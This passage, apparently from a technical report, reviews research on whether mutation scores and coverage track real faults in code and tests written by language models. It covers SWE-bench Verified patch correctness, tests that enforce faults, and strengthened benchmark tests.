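The table compares errors with mutants mainly by their form, which is an imperfect guide to whether the same tests catch both. The corrected delivery function, for example, reports an error when the total is below 0. A mutant that changes this 0 to −1,000 looks almost identical, but for any negative total down to −1,000 it behaves as if the check were missing. Changes that look the same can also behave very differently. Replacing ≥ with > in the delivery function affects only orders of exactly 50, but the same replacement in a loop condition might break every run of a program.

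Researchers measure how alike two faults behave by comparing the tests that fail on each. Wang and colleagues, in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, use a measure called the Ochiai coefficient:

similarity = tests that fail on both ÷ √(tests that fail on the fault × tests that fail on the mutant)

Suppose 4 tests in a suite of 100 fail on a real fault. If 4 tests fail on a mutant, and 3 of them also fail on the fault, the similarity is 3 ÷ √(4 × 4), or 0.75. If all 100 tests fail on another mutant, the similarity is 4 ÷ √(4 × 100), or 0.2. The loose definition of coupling treats both mutants as coupled to the fault, because at least one test that exposes the fault also kills each mutant. The second mutant is nearly useless to a tester because any test in the suite kills it.

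How closely mutants must resemble errors depends on how the mutation score is used. If nobody designed the tests with the mutants in mind, the score can approximate d as long as the tests catch errors and mutants at about the same rate, even if different tests catch each. If a developer or a model adds tests to kill mutants, the rates stay close only when those tests also catch errors. Tests added to kill the join function's mutants can miss its error, because killing them never requires a number like 23 after the first position.

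### Mutants written by language models

Language models can produce changes that no fixed operator would, so several teams have used them to make more realistic mutants. Wang and colleagues built SMART, which gives a model similar examples from 130,000 real bugs and their fixes, then prompts it to mutate one section of a Java method at a time. They also trained small models on 13,760 mutants coupled to real bugs. In one example, the model replaces a count of rows with a count of columns, an easy mistake for a developer to make but one that a tool that swaps signs and constants could not produce.

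SMART was tested on 1,991 real Java bugs. For 93% of the bugs on average, tests that exposed the bug also killed at least one of SMART's mutants, compared with 58% for an earlier way of prompting models. The average similarity between mutants and bugs rose from 0.26 to 0.38. If a bug and a mutant each make the same number of tests fail, a similarity of 0.38 means that 38% of those tests are the same, so even SMART's mutants behave quite differently from the bugs on average. SMART was also trained on past bugs and their fixes, which may not make its mutants more like a model's own errors.

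Sun and colleagues used an agent, a model that can explore a repository and run code, to create mutants. They started with 800 real software issues that developers had fixed, and the agent put new errors into the fixed code, using the five groups described earlier. For example, it might make a function return nothing instead of reporting a missing item, or let a list keep entries from a previous call. The benchmark has 2,636 of these mutants.

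In one comparison, Sun and colleagues had seven models each write test suites from scratch and counted how many mutants of three kinds the suites killed. A standard tool made the first kind by fixed rules, a model made the second from a few examples, and the agent made the third. The last column gives the share of issues for which the tests failed on the original bug and passed on the developers' fix.

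| Model that wrote the tests | Rule-based mutants | Mutants from examples | Agent's mutants | Original bug exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 70% | 64% | 30% |
| Kimi K2 | 74% | 62% | 43% | 15% |
| GLM-4.6 | 74% | 60% | 40% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73% | 55% | 37% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 73% | 53% | 36% | 10% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 72% | 50% | 33% | 12% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 56% | 35% | 26% | 8% |
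| Average | 71% | 55% | 40% | 16% |

All three kinds of mutant rank the seven models in the same order. The mutants that are easiest to generate would therefore have been enough to find which model writes the best tests, although the rule-based scores of the top six are so close that small errors could have reordered them. The choice of mutant greatly affects estimates of remaining error. With p at 0.3, a program that passes has an 11% chance of being wrong when d is 0.71 and a 20% chance when d is 0.40. When d is the average for the original bugs, the chance is more than a quarter.

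Part of the fall from 71% to 40% comes from how Sun and colleagues chose the agent's mutants. They had a model write ten test suites for each issue and kept only mutants that escaped more than three of them. The mutants made from examples weren't filtered this way, and the average for them still fell to 55%, which is about half of the total drop. The last column also isn't strictly comparable with the others. Tests counted as exposing the original bug only if they passed on the correct code. The stated definition of a killed mutant doesn't include this requirement, so tests that fail on everything may have raised the scores in the first three columns.

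In a sample of 100 mutants of each kind, 70% of the agent's mutants and 39% of the rule-based ones were coupled to the original bug. The agent had an advantage because, before making its changes, it could read the tests that exposed the bug. The bugs in this comparison also predate the models' work on these issues.

### Mutants designed to pass the tests

In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a task, a correct solution and the existing tests, and told it to write a subtly faulty version that would pass them all. They used the HumanEval and MBPP problems, whose original suites have about eight and three tests per problem, respectively. They then ran each faulty program against much larger suites for the same problems, and counted it as a verified fault if it passed the original tests but failed a larger suite.

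When it could see the tests, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced a verified fault for 88% of the HumanEval problems and 79% of the MBPP problems. Without the tests, it did so for 12% and 23%. Weaker models benefited less from seeing the tests. GPT-4.1 mini reached 32% on HumanEval with them. Only 4% of the mutants from mutmut, a rule-based tool for Python, were verified faults on HumanEval, and 6% on MBPP.

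Another 65 of Gemini's mutants also passed the larger suites. One of the researchers inspected them and judged 49 to be real faults and 9 to be equivalent to the original. The other 7 involved ambiguities in the task, such as which value to keep when merging dictionaries that share a key.

"Verified" therefore means that the mutant is wrong, though a model trying to write correct code might never make that error. This matters for estimating d, as we can see by calculating how many mutants the original tests killed. The table leaves out mutants that didn't run and those that passed even the larger suites.

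| Source of the mutants | Killed on HumanEval | Killed on MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| mutmut | 92% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, without seeing the tests | 88% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, after seeing the tests | 3% | 1% |

The tests are the same in every row. With p at 0.3, the first HumanEval figure would give a passing program a 3% chance of being wrong, and the last would give it a 29% chance. Neither is a good estimate, because mutmut makes many changes that almost any test would detect, while the last row comes from a deliberate search for gaps in the tests. For most of these problems, a model needs only one attempt to write a wrong program that passes the tests. The last row doesn't measure how often a model writes such a program by accident.

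A developer can still use mutants like these to improve a test suite, because each one shows a specific gap in the tests. But the method starts from a correct solution. Nobody knows whether code that a model has just written is correct, and mutating a faulty program could even repair it.

### Shared blind spots

If a model fails to handle negative totals when it writes the delivery function, it may also leave that mistake out when it writes mutants of the function. Tests written to kill the mutants would then focus on the kinds of mistake the model includes, at the expense of those it leaves out.

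Sun and colleagues checked for a related bias, because the agent that made their mutants ran on Claude Sonnet 4, which might have made the mutants easier for other Claude models to kill. They had DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-Coder make new mutants for all 500 Python issues and compared the results, this time with models improving existing tests. Claude models had no detectable advantage on Claude's mutants. The share of mutants killed changed by less than 1.5 percentage points for each of the seven models, and the ranking hardly changed.

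That result makes bias within a family of models unlikely, but the same result would occur if Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen all tended to miss the same corner cases. The agent also worked from developers' fixes, so the code it was given already contained the checks that a model might have omitted.

There is some evidence that models' errors differ enough for one model to help check another. Dou and colleagues found that at least one of the seven models wrote code that ran but did the wrong thing on 100 of the 140 GitHub functions, while all seven did so on only 7. A model with different weaknesses might well propose mutants that the model that wrote the code would not. However, the seven models varied widely in ability, and today's strongest models may have more errors in common. A vague description can also lead every model to make the same error. In one task Tambon and colleagues examined,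 a stray line break obscured what the function should return, and up to 72% of the bug labels for that task fell into a single pattern.

### Measuring coupling on errors that models really make

The studies of coupling described so far use bugs from human code, and the studies of models' errors count the types of error without testing them against mutants. Errors that models plant deliberately are a poor substitute for those they make naturally. In *Tricky²*, Granger, Khati and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and a smaller OpenAI model insert one error each into thousands of programs, to study how human and model errors interact. They acknowledge that natural errors would be more realistic, but say that collecting them at scale is infeasible because records rarely show which code a model wrote and researchers have little access to companies' code.

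That obstacle applies to code in everyday use, but benchmarks provide plenty of errors that models make naturally. Hamidi and colleagues collected tens of thousands of faulty programs, along with reference solutions that give the correct output for any test. Researchers could measure coupling directly on programs like these.

In the experiment, researchers would mutate the faulty programs, since a developer has no corrected version. They would run a large pool of varied tests on each faulty program, its mutants and the reference solution. They would compare outputs to determine which tests kill mutants and which expose faults, so weak assertions would not affect the result.

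For each fault, the researchers would then measure how much more likely a test is to expose it if the test also kills a particular mutant. Suppose 5% of all tests expose a fault, but 60% of the tests that kill one mutant do. A test that kills that mutant is twelve times as likely to expose the fault as a test picked at random. If no mutant raises the chance much above 5%, the fault is effectively uncoupled from the mutants, however many of them the suite kills. With thousands of mutants, a few will appear coupled to the fault by chance, so the researchers would have to confirm each link on a second set of tests.

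Running the same procedure on faulty programs that people wrote for the same tasks would provide the comparison that the claim about models lacks. The two sets of faults should be equally hard to trigger, and the researchers should report results separately for slips, misreadings, omissions and the other types. If omissions were uncoupled about equally often in both sets but models made more of them, better operators for slips would do little for model-written code, and testers would have to look for the missing cases in the task description instead. If models' slips were also coupled less often than people's, the problem would lie in the operators, and mutants based on models' past errors might correct it.

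## Whether the scores help when tests are written from faulty code

Someone who tests the delivery function can look up the shop's rule. A language model that receives only the function has to infer the rule from the code. If the code is wrong, the model may treat the program's actual behavior as correct and write a test that passes without revealing the fault.

### How a test comes to assert a fault

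Zhao and colleagues give an example from Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs and their fixes. The method `StringUtils.equals` should return true when two text objects have the same contents, even if they have different Java types, such as String and StringBuilder. The faulty version, bug Lang-14, uses String's own comparison, which returns false whenever the other object isn't a String. It therefore treats the String "abc" and a StringBuilder containing "abc" as different.

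Zhao and colleagues gave one model the fixed and faulty versions of the method separately, with the same instructions. Both times it wrote a test comparing "abc" with a StringBuilder containing "abc". The test from the fixed code expects true, and the test from the faulty code expects false. Because their inputs are identical, both tests run the same lines of the faulty method and trigger the fault. But only the test that expects true detects it. The other test passes on the faulty method and will fail when someone repairs it.

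Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, estimated how much faulty code harms the tests that models write from it. They used 470 short Python tasks and 11 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Each task had a correct program and a faulty one that a model had written. The models wrote tests from five combinations of the task description and the code. The table gives averages over three benchmarks. A test is correct if it passes on the correct program, and only correct tests count towards the last two columns. The last column gives the share of the faulty programs that the tests exposed.

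| What the model received | Correct tests | Line coverage | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description and correct code | 74% | 97% | 78% |
| Description only | 72% | 96% | 69% |
| Correct code only | 62% | 93% | 64% |
| Description and faulty code | 47% | 87% | 63% |
| Faulty code only | 47% | 87% | 42% |

A developer whose program is faulty has no correct version to show the model, so the model has to write tests from the description, the faulty code or both. Tests from the description alone found 69% of the faults, and tests from the faulty code alone found 42%. If the program had a 30% chance of being faulty before testing (p = 0.3), it would still have a 12% chance of being wrong after passing the tests from the description, and a 20% chance after passing those from the faulty code. Coverage differed much less between the two sets of tests. Huang and colleagues left out tests that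 assert the fault, but a coverage tool counts them, so a developer would probably see an even smaller difference in coverage.

Faulty code misled the models less when they had written it themselves. Replacing correct code with faulty code lowered the share of correct tests by 8.5 percentage points when the model had written the code, and by 17 points when the code came from elsewhere. Models that were better at coding were not clearly harder to mislead.

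The effect also appeared in code from real projects, where tests written from correct code found 13.5% of the bugs and tests written from faulty code found 7.1%. But those figures cover only 41 of the 993 bugs that Huang and colleagues tried. For most of the others, the models wrote no correct tests.

In the same study, 35% of the tests written from faulty code passed on the faulty program, compared with 26% of those written from correct code. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) argue in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* that this is a poor measure of how often a model is misled, because faulty and correct programs give the same output for most inputs, so most tests that pass on one also pass on the other. They counted a test as misguided only if it passed on the faulty version and failed on the fixed one. On this stricter measure, models given faulty code still wrote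 significantly more misguided tests, and fewer that exposed the bug.

### Scores of tests written from correct code

Zhao and colleagues studied whether coverage and mutation score track bug detection in model-written tests, using 318 methods with known bugs from the 17 Java projects in Defects4J. They used 11 models, two of which ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, making 13 settings. In each setting, the model wrote one test suite from the faulty version of each method and one from the fixed version. This produced 8,268 suites with 101,123 tests, about 12 per suite. A suite counted as detecting a bug if at least one of its tests passed on the fixed version and failed on the faulty one.

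The suites written from fixed code represent regression tests, which protect working code against later mistakes. For each of the 13 settings, the researchers averaged the scores over all methods and calculated the share of bugs detected. The table gives the Pearson correlation between the two, for whole suites and for suites cut to ten tests each. Modified condition coverage is the strictest kind of coverage in the 2014 experiment by Inozemtseva and Holmes.

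| Score | Whole suites | Ten tests each |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Branch coverage | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Modified condition coverage | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Mutants killed, out of all mutants | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Mutants killed, out of those the tests reached | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Models whose tests covered more branches or killed more mutants tended to catch more bugs. The correlation between mutation score and bugs caught was much weaker when the researchers left out mutants that no test reached. This suggests that the models differed mainly in how much of the code their tests ran, rather than how well the tests checked it.

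Zhao and colleagues drew random sets of 100 methods and compared each set's average score with its share of detected bugs. When all the test suites came from one model, the correlations with coverage were typically below 0.2, so coverage explained less than 4% of the variation. The correlations with mutation score were also weak, which the researchers define as below 0.4. When they mixed suites from all the models, the correlations were 0.39 for branch coverage and 0.48 for mutation score.

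Each model wrote only one suite per version of a method, so comparing suites from the same model means comparing suites for different methods. A team that uses one model and wants to know which functions are risky has to make the same comparison, and the scores would help it very little. The result doesn't show whether a more thorough suite for the same method would have caught more bugs. The experiments that drew many suites for each fault in human code are better evidence on that question.

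The strong correlations between models were also calculated from only 13 points. With that many points, the standard 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.86 runs from about 0.59 to 0.96. The points aren't fully independent, since two models supply two points each. When the researchers pooled the branches or mutants of all methods, so that large methods counted for more, the correlations fell to 0.54 for branch coverage and 0.62 for mutation score. All the tests came from one prompt design, which gave the model the method and the surrounding code, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts might produce different relationships.

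Suite size mattered little, although it had explained much of the correlation in the earlier experiments. Across suites from all the models, the correlation between the number of tests and the mutation score was between −0.11 and 0.10. The correlation between branch coverage and bug detection stayed at 0.86 when suite size was fixed at five or ten tests, but fell to 0.68 when it was fixed at three.

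Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to how the suites were built. Earlier researchers drew a chosen number of tests from a pool for a whole project, so coverage rose with suite size. In their study, a model wrote each suite for one method and decided how many tests the method needed. Size could also have less effect, because most models wrote about ten tests per suite, whereas sizes varied widely in the 2014 experiment.

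### Why coverage and mutation score fail on faulty code

Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with the suites written from the faulty versions, measuring coverage on the faulty code. All the correlations between coverage and bug detection were now weak, including those between models. The Lang-14 tests suggest a reason, because whether a test detects that bug depends on whether it expects true or false, which doesn't affect coverage.

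They did not calculate mutation scores for these suites, because mutation testing requires tests that pass on the original program. If a test already fails there, its failure on a mutant can't be attributed to the mutation. But every test that exposes a fault in the original program fails on it, so mutation testing excludes all of those tests.

Leaving those tests out can give the better suite the lower score. The two testers of the delivery function each tried to kill its absolute-value mutant with an order of −60. Adding that mutant to the original six makes seven. One tester's new test copies the charge of 5, and that suite scores 7/7. The other tester's new test expects an error, so it fails on the original code and the tool leaves it out. The new mutant then survives, and this suite scores 6/7 (86%) even though it is the one that exposes the fault.

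Hamidi and colleagues counted any difference in output as a kill. Under that rule, the failing test could stay in, but both suites would score 7/7 because they use the same inputs.

A tester who expected an error can ignore the lower score because the failing test has revealed the fault. The score is more misleading when a tool repairs or deletes failing tests before anyone sees them.

### Tests that enforce faults as a project grows

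Charoosaei and colleagues studied what happens when developers accept such tests without checking them. They took 145 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python projects, and planted faults in the changed code with ordinary mutation operators. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed but that a model could write a test to expose. They then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the original code, the faulty new code and the difference between them. Haiku wrote a test to cover the changed lines and had up to six rounds to make it pass.

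Such tools normally discard a test that still fails at the end, but the researchers kept these tests to see what they would have revealed.

| Result of the test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on the faulty code, fails on the correct code | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fails on the faulty code, passes on the correct code | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
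| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

The tests in the top row enforce the fault, and were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as those in the next row, which reveal it. A tool that accepts only passing tests would discard all the revealing ones, and 11% to 29% of the tests it accepted would enforce a fault. Coverage of the changed lines could not have distinguished the four groups, because the researchers kept only tests that covered those lines.

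In one SciPy example, the planted fault inverted a check for a missing optimiser, so a call with default settings raised an error. The model wrote a test that expects this error. A mutation tool run on the faulty code could invert the check again, restoring the correct program. The test would fail on this mutant, which counts as killing it, so rejecting the correct program would raise the mutation score. The same can happen with any fault that a single mutation can undo.

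These tests usually kept enforcing the faults as the code changed. Charoosaei and colleagues followed 2,480 pairs of a fault and a test that enforced it through later pull requests. At the end of the period, 83% to 91% of the tests still enforced their faults, and nearly all the other pairs dropped out because someone had rewritten the code. Developers' own tests caught the fault at some point in 36% of the pairs in SciPy, but in only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas. In a simulation that added faults and their tests to the same code one after another, 83% to 92% of the faults still had a working test enforcing them at the end.

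A developer who finds and repairs such a fault will see the test fail, and will have to work out whether the repair or the test is wrong.

The exact percentages may not hold in real projects. The faults were mutants rather than natural errors, and many of the ones that tests revealed were obvious and unrealistic. Charoosaei and colleagues also used only one model, and a stronger one might notice more faults. But if the tool accepted only tests that pass, it would still discard the tests that expose those faults.

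### What remains of the three uses

Of the three uses of a score, comparing test suites remains the most defensible, but mainly for comparing models on code already known to be correct. A team choosing a model to write regression tests could run the candidates on its well-established code and prefer the one whose tests have the highest branch coverage or mutation score. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a survey, similarly treats the results of Zhao and colleagues as a reason to interpret the scores according to the task rather than discard them.

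A minimum score is still useful for finding code that no test runs. It does not protect against tests that treat faulty behavior as correct, and a tool that must reach the minimum using only passing tests may do so by writing such tests.

The scores are least useful for estimating how many errors remain, because the code being tested may be wrong. When researchers had models write tests from faulty code, coverage had almost no relation to whether the tests would find the bug. A high mutation score is no better as a guide if some of the tests that produced it assert faulty behavior as correct.

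### Writing tests from the specification alone

Having a model write tests without showing it the code removes one source of wrong expected values. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, fault detection was about 13 percentage points higher on average when models wrote tests from the task description alone than when they also had the faulty code. Once a model had the code, adding the description improved detection by only about 2 points. Asking the model to reason step by step or to check its own tests did not raise detection to the level reached with the description alone. With self-checking, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote almost twice as many tests as it did from the description alone, but they detected fewer faults.

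Coverage would not have revealed the advantage of writing tests from the description alone. For GPT-5-mini, coverage was 96.6% with the description alone and 96.7% with the description and the code. Tests written from the description alone often triggered fewer faults but detected more, which suggests that their expected values were better. The advantage persisted when the researchers made the descriptions vaguer.

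Many functions have no written specification. For these, Zhao and colleagues had a model write a docstring (a short text that documents code) describing what the method was meant to do, and then write tests from the docstring without the code. For Lang-14, this produced a test that correctly expected true. Across the 318 methods, the approach led to fewer misguided tests and more tests that exposed bugs. Giving the model the docstring alongside the code did not help much.

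*LLM-Based Test Generation* points out that such a docstring still comes from the code. A model can often infer from a name like "equals" what a method should do, but nothing in the delivery function indicates that a negative total is an error. Zhao and colleagues also asked the model to look for missing checks, which might lead it to guess that negative totals need one. It would still have to guess whether the shop wants an error, a charge of 5 or free delivery.

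Tests written from a specification can also be wrong. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, 28% of the tests written from the description alone failed on the correct program. A failing test is therefore only a sign that either the code or the test is wrong, and someone has to check the test against the specification.

Better expected values could also make the scores more informative. Suppose a team improves its inputs so that they trigger 80% of faults instead of 40%. If the oracles flag only 5% of the triggered faults, d rises from 0.02 to 0.04. With p at 0.3, the chance that a passing program is wrong falls only from 29.6% to 29.1%. If the oracles flag half of the triggered faults, the same improvement raises d from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowers the chance from 26% to 20%. A score that tracked input quality would then help estimate the remaining errors.

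Oracles that good may be hard to get for difficult faults. In the study by Hamidi and colleagues, specification-guided oracles raised detection to 29% at best. Zhao and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether coverage and mutation score track bug detection when models write tests without seeing the code.

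## Whether low scores show where wrong programs pass

Developers want to know whether a program that passes its tests is more likely to be wrong if it has an unexecuted line or a surviving mutant. To find out, researchers need programs from models' real attempts at a task, tests that those programs passed, and a stronger check that identifies the wrong ones. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified supplies the first two, and several teams have built stronger checks for it.

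### How SWE-bench accepts a patch

SWE-bench is a collection of resolved issues, such as bug reports, from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives the text of an issue and the project as it was before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The benchmark accepts the patch if it passes both the tests that failed before the developers' own fix, known as the reference patch, and passed after it, and the tests that passed both times, which check for new faults. Agents can run the project's existing tests while they work, but they don't see the tests that decide the result.

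In *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI released a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people had checked. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). They looked for unclear descriptions and for tests that reject correct patches, both of which make models look worse than they are. Many tests that accept wrong patches, which make models look better than they are, remained.

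The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix, a weakness that is simple to correct. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all the projects' tests on 877 accepted patches from three tools, and 68 (7.8%) failed a test that the reference patch passed.

### Tests for uncovered code, then for plausible mistakes

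In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests in two stages, one based on coverage and the other on mutants. They first had GPT-5 write new tests from the issue, the reference patch and the developers' tests, then loosen any test that depended on details of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message. Next, a tool identified the lines in the same function or class as the changed code that affect it or depend on it. The researchers measured which of these lines the tests ran and asked the model for tests that would run the rest.

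In the second stage, the model took each reference patch and wrote up to two mutants meant to be plausible but wrong. Three models voted on whether each mutant was relevant to the issue and whether it was equivalent to the reference patch. If a wrong mutant passed all the tests, the model wrote a test to kill it. If an equivalent mutant failed a test, the model relaxed that test.

Yu, Cao and colleagues then ran the new tests on 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents. The table shows the running totals. The first two patch counts come from the average fall in the agents' scores, since one percentage point across 30 agents and 500 tasks equals 150 patches.

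| Tests added so far | Tasks with a newly rejected patch | Patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First new tests | 190 | 1,551 |
| Tests for uncovered lines | 198 | 1,695 |
| Tests that kill surviving mutants | 251 | 2,184 |

The final tests rejected 19.8% of the accepted patches, and at least one patch in 50.2% of the tasks. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved the agent to fifth place.

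Looking for uncovered lines added only eight tasks and 144 patches. This understates what coverage could contribute, because the first new tests had probably already run much of the uncovered code. The mutants then added another 53 tasks and 489 patches, which means that many wrong patches had passed tests that aimed to run all the relevant code.

In one task, Django, a web framework, had to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The reference patch converts the password to text first. The original test used a password that was already text, so it ran the relevant line without checking for the conversion, and 25 patches that leave the conversion out passed.

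Yu, Cao and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches. They classed 47% as logic errors, 35% as incomplete fixes, and the rest as wrong types, boundary mistakes and other errors. Their later slides on SWE-ABS put the first two shares at 46% and 29%. One patch with a logic error was supposed to show a button to users with permission to add an item, instead of those with permission to change one, but it required both permissions. Most of the errors in the sample were misreadings and omissions of the kind that classical mutation operators imitate poorly.

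Some of the rejections may be unfair. The researchers inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that 53 tasks had a test that checked for something specific to the reference patch. One test checked that a message was no longer than 42 characters, a limit the developers had chosen but that wasn't in the issue. The figures above include these 53 tasks, with their tests corrected. Without these tasks, the new tests reject 1,683 patches, or 15.2%.

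### Starting from surviving mutants

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, looked for surviving mutants first. Their tool, PROBE (called STING in an earlier version of the work), applies 32 rule-based operators to the functions that the reference patch changed. It also prompts a language model with the issue, the reference patch and the tests to write ten mutants that are wrong but likely to pass. The researchers discarded any that seemed equivalent to the reference patch.

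At least one mutant survived in 385 of the 500 tasks, or 77%. The model's mutants survived in 380 tasks and the rule-based ones in 50.

Two of the researchers worked out why the mutants had survived in a sample of 77 tasks. In 43 tasks, the tests tried too few inputs. In 13, the assertions were too weak, and in 6 the tests ignored part of the program's environment, such as a password that was already set. In the other 15, the tests skipped part of the patched code, so coverage could have revealed only about one in five of these gaps.

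The model then wrote tests to kill the surviving mutants. Li and colleagues kept a test only if it passed on the reference patch, failed on at least one surviving mutant, and still passed after they rewrote the reference patch without changing its behaviour. That left 1,014 tests across 211 tasks. In those tasks, the original tests ran an average of 40.8% of the lines in the patched region, and the new tests raised this to 51.6%. Branch coverage rose by 9.5 percentage points, to 51.2%. The share of tasks counted as resolved fell by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points across ten leading agents.

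The new tests failed 329 accepted patches, and all but 12 failed a test based on one of the model's mutants. In one Django task, the developers changed how the function `escape` writes certain characters and updated `urlize`, which reads the result. One agent changed only `escape`. Its patch passed because no test ran text through both functions. A surviving mutant of `urlize` led to a new test that ran text through both.

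A developer who has only the agent's patch could easily miss that mutant, because the tool mutates the functions that a patch changes and the agent's patch doesn't change `urlize`. Both teams made their mutants from the reference patch, and Sun and colleagues made theirs from developers' fixes, so these results show what mutants can reveal to someone who already has a correct program.

### How many accepted patches are wrong

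Wang, Pradel and Liu also gave a model each of the 877 accepted patches with its reference patch and asked for a test that passes on one and fails on the other. The model produced such a test for 260 patches (29.6%).

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write extra tests and reviewed by hand every case where a patch and the reference patch gave different results. They found 26 tasks with inadequate tests. In *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), a model acting as an auditor tried to write tests that an accepted patch would fail and the reference patch would pass. The tests it found lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.8 from 85.0% to 58.2%. This drop represents 134 of the 425 accepted patches, or 31.5%. Ma and colleagues report it as 26.8% of accepted patches, but that figure is the share of all 500 tasks.

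The table puts all these results on the same footing, as shares of accepted patches.

| Study | Accepted patches | What counts as wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Pradel and Liu | 877 from three tools | Fails one of the project's other tests | 7.8% |
| Wang, Pradel and Liu | The same 877 | Fails such a test, or judged wrong on inspection (extrapolated from a sample) | 11% |
| Wang, Pradel and Liu | The same 877 | Differs from the reference patch on a generated test | 29.6% |
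| Yu, Zhu and colleagues | 584 on the 26 tasks with inadequate tests | Fails a reviewed test | 15.7% |
| Yu, Cao and colleagues | 11,041 from 30 agents | Fails a strengthened test | 19.8% |
| Li and colleagues | About 3,850 from ten agents | Fails a test that kills a surviving mutant | 8.5% |
| Ma and colleagues | 425 from Claude Opus 4.8 | Differs from the reference patch on an auditor's test | 31.5% |

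Much of the spread comes from how "wrong" is defined. Wang, Pradel and Liu inspected 77 of the patches that behaved differently from the reference patch. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51, often because the issue didn't say what should happen. Their estimate of 11% leaves out the undecided patches. If all of those were wrong, it would be about 31%.

The number of patches rejected also depends on the tests, even when the patches are the same. TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, the agent that had ranked first for Yu, Cao and colleagues, had 394 accepted patches. Their tests rejected 83 of these, while those of Li and colleagues rejected 32. Li and colleagues screened their tests more strictly and had new ones for only 211 tasks, so no patch for the other 289 could fail. When Li and colleagues ran UTBoost on the same ten agents, it rejected 129 patches,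 but their own tests had rejected only 14 of those. Each set of tests evidently misses many errors that another would catch.

The number of tasks affects the estimate by Yu, Zhu and colleagues in the opposite direction, because their 15.7% covers only tasks in which they had already found a gap. UTBoost's tests rejected 1% of the 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents.

The choice of agents may matter less than expected. The three tools that Wang, Pradel and Liu studied resolved between 53% and 62% of the tasks, far fewer than Claude Opus 4.8, yet in both studies about 30% of accepted patches differ from the reference patch. Newer models' accepted patches may still be more reliable, because the auditor in the later study may have been better at finding differences.

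*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies but does not combine their error rates, because the studies include different patches and use different ways of judging correctness. On SWE-bench Verified, 8% is a reasonable lower estimate of these agents' error rate, since it comes from the projects' own tests. Rates near 30% include many patches that may be acceptable alternatives.

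### A gap is not yet a wrong program

A surviving mutant shows only that a wrong program could pass the tests. For example, a mutant with > in place of ≥ passes the first two delivery tests, but a model that writes ≥ has made no mistake there.

The results of Li and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how often wrong patches passed because of such gaps. Ten agents could have had at most 2,110 accepted patches on the 211 tasks with new tests, so at least 16% of the accepted patches on those tasks were wrong. If the agents did about as well on these tasks as on the others, about 20% were wrong, and the other 80% passed tests written specifically to close a known gap.

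To know whether gaps point to wrong programs, we would also need the rate of wrong programs on tasks without gaps, and none of these studies measured it. Li and colleagues wrote no tests for tasks without survivors, so they could not have found wrong patches there. Yu, Cao and colleagues count a task as strengthened only if their tests reject a previously accepted patch, so the other tasks have no rejected patches by definition. Yu, Zhu and colleagues also used agents' patches to find their 26 tasks, by comparing them with the reference patches.

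Combining the published totals gives a partial answer for rule-based mutants. They survived in only 50 tasks, while Yu, Cao and colleagues rejected accepted patches in 251. So at least 201 of the 450 tasks with no surviving rule-based mutant (45% or more) had a wrong accepted patch. The share is still at least 35% without the 53 tasks whose new tests needed correction.

We can also compare the mutation score with d, the share of wrong programs that tests catch. Thirty agents each attempted 500 tasks, and of these 15,000 attempts the original tests rejected 3,959 and the strengthened tests another 2,184. If all the rejected attempts were wrong, then p, the share of attempts that were wrong, was 0.41, and the original tests caught 64% of the wrong ones. But if the tests killed every rule-based mutant in 90% of the tasks, the average mutation score across tasks was at least 90%, assuming that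 the operators produced mutants for nearly all tasks. If d were 0.9, an accepted patch would have at most a 6% chance of being wrong, compared with the 20% that Yu, Cao and colleagues found.

This comparison is rough because Li and colleagues made the mutants from correct code, and some of the rejected patches were probably correct. But the strengthened tests must also miss some errors, which would lower d further.

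Mutants written by a model have the opposite problem, because they survive in most tasks. Even if every wrong accepted patch were in the 385 tasks with a survivor, about 26% of accepted patches there would be wrong, compared with 20% overall, assuming that accepted patches are spread evenly across tasks. A survivor would therefore hardly change a developer's estimate of the chance that a patch is wrong. The absence of a survivor would be far more informative in that case, since every patch accepted in the other 115 tasks would be correct. The published totals don't show whether this is so, because they are consistent with wrong patches in none of the 115 tasks or in all of them.

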